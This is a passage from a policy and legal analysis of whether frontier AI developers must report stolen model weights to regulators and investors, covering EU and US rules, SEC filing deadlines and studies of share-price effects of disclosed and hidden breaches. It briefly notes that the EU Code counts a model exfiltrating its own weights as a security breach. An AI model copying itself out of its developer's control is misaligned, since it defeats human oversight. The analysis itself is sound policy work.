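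The hardest objection to answer is that secret reports leak, as Cathedral's report on Anthropic did. Arnold and Llerena ask for clear rules on confidentiality, but they also want agencies to share reports with governors, legislatures, federal officials and close allies. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely. A bare notice would limit the damage by leaving out how the thief got in, but it would still contain the most newsworthy fact, that the theft happened.

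Requiring companies to report what they discover might also discourage them from looking. Arnold and Llerena raise this problem with risk assessments, which companies could skip or do badly if only a thorough one led to a report, and propose minimum standards for the assessments. The same reasoning suggests pairing a duty to report theft with a minimum standard for monitoring the systems that hold the weights.

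The case for reporting a theft without waiting for harm looks stronger than the case against, at least when the report is confidential and goes to a body that can act on it. The objections are more serious for incident reporting in general than for model theft, which is rare and fairly well defined.

### The European Union

European rules come closest to requiring a report of a theft that has hurt nobody. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to protect them with adequate cybersecurity and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't clearly cover theft. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations,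 and serious harm to property or the environment.

Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help developers comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter sets reporting deadlines that depend on the kind of incident. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. The Code lists the exfiltration of model weights, whether by a thief or by the model itself, as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach.

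The Code's drafters probably wouldn't have set a deadline for reporting stolen weights unless they thought such a theft was normally reportable. A developer's lawyer could still argue that the five days start only if the theft also meets the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires harm. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered.

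The Code is also voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, but the Act's duties are binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must find another way to comply with Article 55, and it could more easily claim that a theft without injuries isn't a serious incident. It's unclear how far the duty to report extends to a model never released in Europe.

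The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act binds officials to confidentiality, but Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) lets them share information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, which they see as an opportunity for the United States. Under the Act, an American developer might have to tell Brussels about the theft of its model before it had any duty to tell Washington.

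The EU's NIS2 Directive could also apply to some developers. It covers important companies in listed sectors, such as cloud computing and data centres. AI development isn't a listed sector, so the directive would probably cover Google because of its cloud business but might not cover a developer that only trains models and sells access to them. A covered company must send its national authority an early warning of any significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. For cloud providers and some other digital businesses, a 2024 Commission regulation treats the theft of the company's trade secrets as significant, and secret weights would very likely count as trade secrets.

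NIS2 is also unusual in letting officials make an incident public. After consulting the company, the national authority can announce a significant incident, or order the company to do so, if public awareness is needed to deal with it or disclosure is otherwise in the public interest. It is unclear whether an authority would use this power for a stolen model. It might defer to its country's intelligence service, which would have its own reasons to keep the theft secret.

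Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting in their products and severe incidents that affect the products' security, with a first warning within 24 hours. Copying weights from a developer's own servers is neither. If the thief got in through a flaw in software that the developer also sells, the developer would have to report the flaw and tell affected users about it, but might not have to mention the weights.

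### The American rule that would cover a quiet theft

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a rule making companies report serious cyber incidents. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024. It sent the final version for White House review on 1 October 2026, after missing its own September target, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The review was still under way on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Companies have no duty under the rule until CISA publishes it and it takes effect, which is expected in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Until then, reporting to CISA is voluntary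 for most companies.

The proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology. An organisation could qualify either by its size or by meeting criteria specific to its sector, according to Poireault's news feature *US* (2026). Leading AI developers are far too big to count as small businesses, so the proposal would almost certainly cover them. The final rule may be narrower. At town halls in 2026, CISA officials repeatedly asked for concrete suggestions about refining the definition of a covered organisation, but didn't promise to narrow it, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026).

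CIRCIA matters here because its trigger doesn't depend on injury or personal data. Covington lists four tests and says that meeting any one of them is enough:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability;
- a serious effect on safety and resilience;
- a significant disruption of operations;
- a significant compromise through a third party.

Stealing a complete frontier model causes a loss of confidentiality, and a developer could hardly deny that the loss is substantial. The company would have 72 hours to report the theft to CISA after it "reasonably believes" the incident has occurred. It could skip the report if it had already told another federal agency that has an agreement to share information with CISA.

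The reports would be confidential because CIRCIA exempts them from public records requests. It also limits how regulators can use them against the company that filed them. If a company doesn't report, CISA may request information and then issue a subpoena, which the Justice Department can ask a court to enforce. CIRCIA sets no fixed fine for a late report, so a company that had hidden a theft would have little to fear from the law unless CISA already suspected something.

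### Defence contracts and personal data

Some AI developers also work for the US military. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that defence contractors with security clearances must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours. The contract clause behind this duty covers only incidents that affect protected defence information, the systems that hold it, or a contractor's ability to provide support that the department has designated as operationally critical. Stealing a commercial model's weights would not ordinarily affect any of these, but the duty might well apply if the thief copied a version of the model trained on military data, or passed through a network that also held defence documents. The department must protect the information it receives. A contractor that fails to report risks losing the contract and being sued.

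Personal data laws are the most likely to make a breach public, because they require companies to notify the people affected. Every US state has such a law, which usually applies when a company loses a person's name together with something sensitive, such as a social security or driving licence number. Many states also require companies to notify the attorney general, and some attorneys general publish the notices. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company has 72 hours to notify its data protection authority of any personal data breach that's likely to put people at risk, and it must also tell those people if the risk is high.

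Stolen weights would usually fall outside the state laws because a model's weights aren't a list of names and numbers. European law is less clear. Models can memorise parts of their training data, and in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, decided that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. If someone could extract real people's details from the stolen weights with reasonable effort, the theft might be a personal data breach. The developer could argue, perhaps rightly, that the risk to any one person is small, but it would have to assess that risk and keep a record of the assessment.

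### One theft under all of these laws

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a large private developer in San Francisco finds that someone has copied the complete weights of its newest released model to a server abroad. Nobody has been hurt, and the thief took no personal data. The company sells the model in New York, Illinois and the EU, and has signed the European Code. Its work on a small defence contract is on a separate network that the intruder never reached. The company doesn't run a cloud business.

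The company doesn't have to report to California, New York or Illinois, because the theft hasn't resulted in death or bodily injury. It doesn't have to tell the Department of War either. The duties under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act also don't apply, assuming the thief didn't use a flaw in one of the company's products. The company should check whether the weights contain recoverable personal data. If they don't, it has no one to notify under privacy law.

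The AI Office in Brussels should get a report by Saturday 6 March. If the CIRCIA rule has taken effect by then in roughly its proposed form, CISA should get one by Thursday 4 March. Both reports are confidential. The developer is a private company, so it doesn't file the Form 8-K that listed companies use to announce material cyber incidents under Item 1.05. It could therefore comply with all these laws without telling the public about the theft.

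Small changes to the facts would change who hears about the theft. If the intruder had also copied employees' payroll records, the company would have to write to those employees, and reporters would probably find out within weeks. But the letters would only need to describe the personal data, so the public could learn of the breach without learning that the company had lost a model. If the company ran a large cloud service in Europe, a national authority might get the first warning by Tuesday and could in principle announce the theft itself. If someone later used the stolen model to injure people, the three states would require reports, but those would also be confidential.

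The last column of the table shows how each duty applies to the theft described above. "Confidential" means the public can't normally obtain the report.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline and recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty | Applies to this theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, Office of Emergency Services | Confidential, with an anonymised annual summary | $1m per violation | No |
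| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, office in the Department of Financial Services | Confidential, with an anonymised annual summary | $1m, then $3m | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, emergency agency and attorney general | Confidential, with an anonymised annual summary | $1m, then $3m | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident; the Code names exfiltration of weights | 5 days, AI Office | Confidential | 3% of turnover or €15m | Probably |
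| EU, NIS2 | Significant incident at a company in a listed sector | 24 hours, then 72 hours, national authority | Authority can make the incident public | €10m or 2% of turnover, or more in some countries | No, unless the developer is in a listed sector |
| EU, Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited flaw or severe incident affecting a product | 24 hours, then 72 hours, national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mostly confidential, but affected users must hear | €15m or 2.5% of turnover | No, unless a product flaw was involved |
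| US, CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours, CISA | Confidential | No fixed fine; subpoena and court order | Probably, once in force |
| US defence contracts | Incident affecting defence information or critical support | 72 hours, Department of War | Confidential | Loss of contract, lawsuits | No |
| US state breach laws | Loss of listed personal data | Varies, affected people and often the attorney general | Often becomes public | Varies | No |
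| EU, GDPR | Personal data breach that puts people at risk | 72 hours, data protection authority; affected people if the risk is high | Often becomes public if people are notified | €10m or 2% of turnover | No, unless the weights reveal personal data |

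## When must a listed developer tell investors?

The developer in that example could stay silent because it was private. A company listed on a US stock exchange must publicly disclose a cyber incident if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would think it important. Until 2026 this duty mattered little for frontier AI, because the listed developers, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, had much larger businesses besides their models, and the specialist developers were private. Then SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, and Anthropic followed on 19 November. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, according to The Tech Portal, and it sells little apart from its models. OpenAI has reportedly filed confidentially to list too.

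### From discovery to filing

The duty to tell investors comes from Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023. It applies to "cybersecurity incidents". These are unauthorised events on a company's information systems, or conducted through them, that jeopardise the systems or the information they hold, according to the definition quoted in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five financial trade groups. Copying weights over a network clearly qualifies, and so would an engineer copying them without permission. A recording device hidden in a conference room might not, because it need not involve the company's computers.

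The deadline runs from the company's decision that the incident is material, not from the discovery of the theft. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". In the document adopting the rule, the SEC (2023) gave examples of unreasonable delay, such as postponing the board committee meeting that would make the decision, or lengthening the company's own deadlines for assessing incidents. A company can't wait for a complete investigation if it already knows enough to judge whether the incident is material. The Commission considers a company likely to know enough before the investigation ends if, for example, the incident affects its "crown jewels" or involves the theft of large quantities of particularly important data.

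A developer that knows someone has taken the complete file of its best model would probably have to decide within days whether the theft is material, even if it doesn't know who has the file. A developer that has found only a large, unexplained transfer could reasonably take longer. Either can warn the government and other developers before it decides, because the Commission said that sharing information doesn't in itself amount to deciding that an incident is material.

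Once the company decides that the theft is material, it has four business days to file. The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material effects on the company. If the company doesn't yet have some of this information, it must say so and amend the filing later.

The company doesn't have to name the thief, or give technical details about its systems, vulnerabilities or planned response that would hamper that response. The Commission dropped a proposed requirement to say whether anyone had stolen data, but noted that some incidents may still call for a discussion of data theft or lost intellectual property. A company whose model weights were stolen would probably have to mention them to describe the material aspects of the theft.

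Some companies had asked to disclose an incident only after they had contained it. The Commission refused because investors need timely information, though it accepted that an announcement might occasionally tip off an attacker.

On 12 January 2024, Microsoft detected that Russian state hackers had been reading the email of some senior staff. It filed under Item 1.05 only four business days later, on 19 January, and said the intrusion hadn't had a material effect on its operations. In March it amended the filing to add that the hackers had used what they found to reach some of its source code.

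Missing the deadline has limited consequences. A company that files late keeps its access to the short form for registering new shares, and the rule gives it limited protection from fraud claims over the failure to file. That protection doesn't cover false statements.

### When the government wants the filing delayed

The US Attorney General can delay an Item 1.05 filing by finding that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifying the Commission in writing. The first delay lasts up to 30 days from the date the filing was due, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can grant a final extension of up to 60 days, but only on national security grounds. After that, the Commission would have to grant any further delay.

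If the developer in the March 2027 example were listed and decided on Monday 8 March that the theft was material, its filing would be due on Friday 12 March. The successive postponements could move that date to 11 April, then 11 May, then 10 July.

To justify a delay, the danger has to come from publishing the news, not just from the stolen model. Justice Department guidelines from December 2023 give examples, such as an attack that used a technique with no well-known defence, or a disclosure that would expose a confidential source. The first could apply to stolen weights if the thief's method still worked at other laboratories, and the second if an intelligence service had told the company about the theft. Neither reason would last indefinitely, though the theft is permanent. The company also has to request a delay promptly, because the FBI, which receives the requests, expects to hear as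 soon as the company decides the incident is material.

Another Commission rule bars classified information from filings, with no time limit. A developer that knew about the theft only from a classified briefing might have nothing it could lawfully file.

A postponement also creates a problem with share trading. The Commission saw no need for a special ban on insider trading between the materiality decision and the filing, partly because the interval is short. Existing law already forbids insiders from trading on important secrets. A full postponement would stretch that interval from four business days to about four months. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days after the listing, but employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. If Anthropic suddenly stopped its staff from selling, investors might guess that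 something was wrong.

F5, which makes products for managing and protecting network traffic, is probably the best precedent for a listed developer whose model weights are stolen. It learned on 9 August 2025 that hackers it believed were working for a state had gained long-term access to its systems. On 12 September the Justice Department determined that a delay in disclosure was warranted, and F5 filed its disclosure on 15 October, 67 days after the discovery.

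The hackers had downloaded some of the source code for F5's main product, BIG-IP, and information about flaws in it that F5 was still fixing. They had also taken details of how a small percentage of customers had set up their systems. F5 said it knew of no critical flaws that it hadn't yet disclosed, and of nobody exploiting any of the undisclosed flaws. It released fixes on the day it filed, which suggests the delay was meant to allow time to prepare them.

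F5 didn't say when it decided that the theft was material. If the filing was originally due on 15 September, the dates would fit a single 30-day postponement, and F5 would have made the decision around 9 September, a month after the discovery. In that case, F5 took about as long to judge the incident as the government's delay lasted.

F5 said the theft hadn't had a material effect on its operations, but its shares fell by about a tenth the next day. Later that month it forecast revenue growth of 0% to 4% for the coming year, partly because it expected the breach to disrupt sales.

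The intruders took a copy of valuable intellectual property and F5 kept the original, as would happen if a thief copied a model's weights. But F5 sells security, and its customers had to install urgent fixes because of what the hackers knew. A model developer's customers would have nothing to fix, so they might be less worried. However, F5 could make the stolen information about flaws less useful by fixing them, and a model developer has no similar way to make stolen weights less useful.

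### Would a reasonable investor care about stolen weights?

Investors might consider the theft important because the model may be the company's main asset. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, so its offer price valued it at about 16 times a year's revenue at that rate. People paying that much are betting that Anthropic will keep its lead. A theft that helped a rival catch up could make that less likely long before it affected sales. The Commission also lists harm to competitiveness and reputation among the possible material effects, and it refused to set a financial threshold because some serious harms are hard to quantify.

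The argument against is that the company may not lose any customers if the thief never sells access to the model. An intelligence service might keep the copy in its own data centre and use it for hacking or research. A thief who wanted to compete would need a lot of computing power and customers willing to trust a stolen product. Developers also replace models quickly. Anthropic followed Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 about two months later, so a stolen copy might be out of date before the thief had built a business around it.

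When an event's consequences are uncertain, US courts consider both how likely the harm is and how large it would be. Suppose there's a 2% chance that a theft eventually costs Anthropic a tenth of its $1.1 trillion value. The expected loss is $2.2 billion, more than twice its operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but only 0.2% of its value. With a 20% chance, the expected loss is $22 billion, or 2% of its value. I made up these probabilities to show how much the expected loss could vary with who the thief is, which the company may not know when it has to decide whether to disclose.

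Whether a developer must tell investors about a theft depends on more than the threat to the public. If someone used a stolen model to attack a power grid, investors would care because of the lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers that might follow. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes how Paul Atkins, who chairs the Commission, wants disclosure to focus on what matters financially to investors. But harm to the public may lead fairly directly to financial harm for the developer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that the insurance industry as a whole might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Uninsured liability for what a thief does with its model would give a developer a financial reason to consider the theft important, although it's uncertain whether courts would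 hold the developer responsible.

I think a company like Anthropic would struggle to argue that the theft of its complete, current flagship model was immaterial. Materiality is less clear if the thief takes an old model or an incomplete copy, or if the developer is Alphabet, Microsoft or SpaceX, where the model accounts for a smaller share of the company's value. The same theft could therefore be material at one developer and not at another, even if the public faced the same danger. The Commission tells companies to resolve doubts in favour of investors, but the company makes the first judgment in private, and outsiders can challenge it only if they find out about the theft.

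### Describing a theft as something that might happen

A company that has decided a theft isn't material, or hasn't decided yet, still has to be careful about what it says. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, prohibits half-truths, meaning statements that mislead because they leave out an important fact. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* that silence alone doesn't break the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. But a listed company can't stay silent, because its regular reports describe the risks it faces. If it warns that hackers could steal its models when it knows they already have, investors may reasonably conclude that no theft has happened.

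In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data, but its parent company, Alphabet, said in its next quarterly reports that its risks hadn't materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue over those reports, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

In October 2024 the Commission settled with four companies over how they had described intrusions linked to the hacking of SolarWinds, a maker of network software that Russian intelligence had compromised. The four paid about $7 million in total without admitting or denying the findings:

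- Unisys paid $4 million. It had described cyberattacks as hypothetical although it knew about two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data.
- Avaya paid $1 million. It said the hackers had accessed a limited number of emails, but it knew they had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage.
- Check Point paid $995,000. It had described intrusions only in generic terms.
- Mimecast paid $990,000. It had disclosed the theft of some source code but not what kind of code it was, or that the hackers had taken half or more of the code for some components.

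The Mimecast case matters most for AI developers. A company could admit that an intruder had reached "some model files" and still mislead investors if the files were most of its flagship model. Fireworks, which isn't listed, used the similarly vague phrase "incomplete models".

Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They accused their colleagues of second-guessing victims of an attack and punishing them for omitting details that investors wouldn't have found important. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the Commission's separate lawsuit against SolarWinds and its security chief, finding among other things that the company's warnings about cyberattacks had been stark enough. The Commission, under new leadership, dropped the rest in November 2025. Dropping the case didn't undo the four settlements, but the Commission is probably less likely to bring similar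 cases now.

A developer would be rash to count on that. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* (2026) reported in January that lawyers still expected the Commission to scrutinise what companies say about cybersecurity. Shareholders can also sue, as they did over Google+. And a later Commission could bring cases again, as an earlier one did when it fined Yahoo for concealing a breach.

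Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to potential investors, includes warnings of this type. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned that hackers could gain access to proprietary information, including information about its models. The hackers could be working for a state, be employees, or have been hired under a false identity. If nobody has stolen Anthropic's weights, it's accurate to describe that theft as a possibility. Describing access to other information only as a possibility is less straightforward, because Cathedral's testers had read internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models a few weeks earlier, and a complete account would mention that. But the Washington Post reported the intrusion on 26 October, the day the prospectus became public, so investors would struggle to argue that Anthropic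 had hidden it from them.

The Attorney General's postponement covers only the Item 1.05 filing, so it doesn't solve the problem of half-truths. A full postponement lasts 120 days, longer than a quarter, so a company that reports quarterly would normally have to publish a report while the theft was still secret. It could hardly repeat its usual warning that theft "could" happen, but if it said that theft had happened, or removed the warning, careful readers would notice.

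Atkins has suggested that the Commission could protect companies from liability for leaving out generic risks that are likely to affect most companies, according to GRIP, a compliance news service. A company that left out a standard warning about hackers would then have no such warning that a theft could make misleading. But most companies don't face the risk of a frontier model being stolen, so a developer would probably still have to discuss it.

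### Companies that are not yet listed

Item 1.05 doesn't apply to a private company, but the rule against fraud applies whenever anyone sells its shares. In 2018 the Commission charged the blood-testing company Theranos, which was never listed, with defrauding investors of more than $700 million. Frontier developers sell a lot of shares and other securities before they list. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to prospectus figures that thezvi discusses.

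A private developer can tell the investors in a funding round about a theft under a confidentiality agreement and let them decide whether to buy, which a listed developer mostly cannot do. If an investor asks whether anyone has stolen the company's models, falsely answering no would very likely be fraud. Company-organised sales of employees' shares to outside investors are riskier, because some of the sellers may know about a theft that the buyers don't.

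A theft discovered in the months before a listing is probably the hardest to keep secret. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. The prospectus became public on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November, 171 days after the announcement. The table shows what a company in Anthropic's position would have had to do about a material theft discovered at each stage.

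| When the company finds the theft | Anthropic's dates in 2026 | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| After the confidential draft | 1 June to 26 October | Add the theft before publishing the prospectus |
| After the prospectus is public | 26 October to 18 November | Amend the prospectus and tell buyers before they commit to a price |
| After pricing, before trading | Night of 18 November | Tell the banks running the sale, which may refuse to complete it, and start the Item 1.05 process |
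| After trading starts | From 19 November | Follow Item 1.05 |

A misleading prospectus carries more legal risk for a company than a misleading quarterly report. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue over a material misstatement without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Anthropic sold shares worth $81.3 billion, so if a court found that its prospectus had misleadingly omitted a theft, and the shares had fallen 10% below the offer price as a result, damages could in principle reach about $8 billion.

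Even an honest mistake could lead to a lawsuit. Suppose a thief took a company's model weights in September, the company stated in its November prospectus that nobody had stolen its models, and it discovered the theft in January. The statement would have been untrue when the company made it, although the company believed it. Lawyers therefore prefer wording such as "we are not aware of any theft", which is true as long as the company didn't know.

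The Attorney General can postpone an Item 1.05 filing but not disclosure in a prospectus. If the government wanted a theft kept secret in the weeks before a listing, it could classify the information, or the company could put off the sale. But Anthropic's listing was the largest on record, and if it had been called off without explanation, investors and journalists would have looked for a reason.

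### Will the rule survive?

Item 1.05 was still in force at the end of November 2026. SIFMA and four other financial trade groups petitioned the Commission to drop it in May 2025 and repeated the request in their letter of April 2026. They argue that general rules already require companies to disclose material incidents, and that companies can announce them under Item 8.01, which covers other events a company considers important. Item 8.01 is voluntary, though, so a company that wanted to keep a theft quiet could choose not to use it.

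The Commission has proposed many other changes to disclosure rules, but neither Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda* (October 2026) nor A&O Shearman's survey of 23 November mentions a proposal to drop Item 1.05. One could still follow, because the Commission is reviewing its disclosure rules and its chairman is sympathetic to the trade groups' general view that companies should disclose what is material without special rules for each topic.

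If the rule were repealed, a listed developer would still have to avoid half-truths, but investors might first learn of a theft from a regular report. In 2023 the SEC decided against relying on regular reports because the delay could range from weeks to months, depending on when in the reporting cycle an incident occurred. The delay could grow if the SEC adopts its May 2026 proposal to let companies report every six months instead of every three. A developer that reported twice a year and discovered a theft in March, just after publishing its annual report, might not tell investors until its half-year report in the summer.

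## What does disclosure cost a company, and what does concealment cost?

Where the law lets a developer stay silent about a theft, its directors will compare the costs of disclosing and concealing it. Economists have measured how hundreds of companies fared after cyberattacks, mostly from their share prices. No frontier developer is known to have had a model stolen, so these results need some adjusting to apply to model theft.

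### How far share prices fall

Most of this research consists of event studies. Researchers measure how much a company's share price moved in the days around an announcement, usually subtract the whole market's movement, and treat the remainder as investors' estimate of the damage.

*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kim and colleagues, 2020) measures how share prices responded to the announcement of attacks between 2005 and 2017 in which hackers took personal information from US companies. Shares fell by 0.84% on average over the three days around the announcement. The fall was 1.09% in the 118 cases where hackers took financial details, such as card or social security numbers, and 0.23%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the 47 cases where they took only other personal data. The difference between the two groups is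 only suggestive, because it wasn't statistically significant over three days and passed only a lenient test over five.

Shareholders lost about $24 billion in 21 attacks with known costs, and investigations, repairs and penalties accounted for less than a tenth of that. Kamiya and colleagues attributed much of the rest to damaged reputation, and found that the attacked companies' sales growth slowed by about 3 percentage points compared with similar companies. But they counted only attacks after which the shares fell, so ordinary drops in share prices inflate the $24 billion.

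*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 filings that 36 companies made under Item 1.05, which the SEC introduced in its 2023 rule. It found that shares fell by an average of 3.07% from the day before the filing to five trading days after it. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%.

This result is shaky, though it would be comforting for a company the size of Anthropic if it held. Block didn't adjust for the market's movements. Block also counted every filing as a separate incident, although a second filing may only update the first. Companies seem to have been sorted by their value at the time of the study, so one whose shares collapsed after an attack could have landed in the small group because of the collapse.

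Item 1.05 filings are an unusual sample. The law firm Debevoise (2025) counted 26 companies that had used the item by February 2025, and noted that many early filings reported no material impact. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) analysed 309 filings about cyber incidents, of which only 48 carry Item 1.05. Even after the rule took effect, companies reported about two thirds of such incidents under other items.

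How a company announces a breach may also affect what disclosure costs it. In a doctoral thesis, *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets*, Bell (2026) found that investors reacted more strongly to 8-K filings than to other breach announcements, even after allowing for severity. Either the filings contain better information or investors find them easier to use. A listed developer can't assume that a filing would cost it as little as a blog post has cost other companies.

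### Do investors punish concealment?

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares attacks that companies announced with attacks that they hid and outsiders uncovered. It covers 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47 cases, the company had known about the attack for at least two days but had not disclosed it when outsiders discovered it. The companies called the remaining 86 attacks immaterial.

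Shares fell by an average of 0.72% in the 30 trading days after a disclosed attack and by 3.56% in the 30 trading days after a hidden one came out.

| Study | Group | Cases | Period measured | Average change in share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiya and colleagues | Financial data taken | 118 | 3 days | −1.09% |
| Kamiya and colleagues | Other personal data taken | 47 | 3 days | −0.23% |
| Amir and colleagues | Company disclosed the attack | 143 | 30 trading days | −0.72% |
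| Amir and colleagues | Company hid it, outsiders found out | 47 | 30 trading days | −3.56% |
| Block | Worth less than $2 billion | 24 | 5 trading days | −7.49% |
| Block | Worth more | 29 | 5 trading days | +0.43% |

Companies may hide the attacks that would have hurt them most anyway, and Amir and colleagues think this explains much of the fivefold gap in cost between hidden and disclosed attacks. The hidden attacks scored 4.92 out of 10 on an index of severity, against 4.32 for the disclosed ones. In the few cases where companies put a figure on the damage, it averaged 1.81% of the company's value for hidden attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones.

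Among the 38 companies that had estimated their damage, the share prices of those that had hidden the attack fell about 2.3 percentage points more over three days than the damage explained. That looks like a penalty for concealment, but it falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and over 30 trading days the extra loss could easily be chance.

Their other test used the fact that 25 states and Puerto Rico require companies to notify the attorney general of certain breaches. Companies incorporated in those places hid 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19.0% for companies incorporated elsewhere. The state of incorporation shouldn't affect how bad an attack is, so any difference in returns it produces ought to come from concealment alone. The penalty for concealment disappeared on this test. Hiding an attack seemed to raise the three-day return by 20 percentage points,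 which is implausible and suggests that the test is too weak to settle anything. State breach laws also usually depend on where the affected customers live, so the state of incorporation should hardly change a company's duties.

So nobody knows how much of the gap is a punishment for concealment. A director can't assume that getting caught costs a company 3.56%, or that the same attack would have cost 0.72% if the company had announced it.

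Amir and colleagues also used a model from accounting theory to work out when hiding an attack pays. Investors value every company slightly lower because it may be hiding an attack, so silence has a cost even if the secret holds. If investors think there is a chance *q* of a hidden attack and expect one to cost *L*, silence costs *q* × *L*. A manager who cares only about the share price will announce an attack that does less damage than *q* × *L* and hide one that does more.

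The estimate of *q* uses 3.56% as *L* and assumes that losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and the point at which managers start hiding them. That point is therefore twice the average loss of 0.72%, or 1.44%, and dividing it by 3.56% gives a *q* of about 40%. On this estimate, companies disclose an attack only when investors already think there's at least a 40% chance that one has happened. Other assumptions give anything from 20% to 69%.

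For stolen weights, investors' suspicion is probably far below any of these figures, because they have never seen a confirmed case. Suppose they put the chance of a hidden theft at 5% and thought one would cost a tenth of the company's value. Silence would then cost 0.5% of that value, and managers would hide any theft they expected to cost more. Under this model, developers would keep quiet about the thefts that matter most to investors, though the model leaves out the chance that someone else reveals them.

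### Why a stolen model is different

Nearly all of this evidence concerns customers' data. Kamiya and colleagues studied only attacks that took personal information. Amir and colleagues grouped the theft of intellectual property with attacks that knocked services offline. Companies' shares fell by 0.77% over three days after attacks in that mixed group, against 0.30% after breaches of confidential data. Losing secrets may therefore cost a company more, but the mixed group can't establish that.

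When someone steals customers' card numbers, the customers may sue or leave, and the company has to write to them and often pays to monitor their credit. A theft of model weights alone takes nothing from customers, so the company avoids those costs. It loses some of its lead over rivals instead, which is harder to price. If Anthropic, valued at $1.1 trillion, lost the same share of its value as the average company does after a theft of financial data, it would lose about $12 billion. A fall of about a tenth, like F5's, would be about $110 billion. Past cases can't narrow this range much.

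In *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026) compared the accounts, rather than the share prices, of companies hit by 338 attacks with those of similar companies. Three quarters after a data breach, the victims' liabilities were about 13% higher than they would otherwise have been, apparently because they had borrowed to repair and upgrade their systems, but their operating income showed no lasting fall. Ransomware, which locks up a victim's systems, reduced earnings but barely changed liabilities.

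The theft of a model's weights doesn't interrupt the developer's operations, so its financial effect would probably be closer to that of a data breach. The developer would have to spend heavily on security, but its revenue would continue. Much of that spending would be necessary even if it kept the theft secret, because it would still need to fix the vulnerability.

### Lawsuits, customers, insurers and rivals

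Lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically, according to *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), which summarizes research by Amir and colleagues. They suspect that most companies that stay silent do so because they fear litigation, even when they say the attack was immaterial. Yet high-tech companies, which are sued more often, made up 22% of the companies that disclosed an attack and only 9% of those that hid one. The threat of a lawsuit over a cover-up may push some companies to disclose, though high-tech companies may also be better at dealing with attacks.

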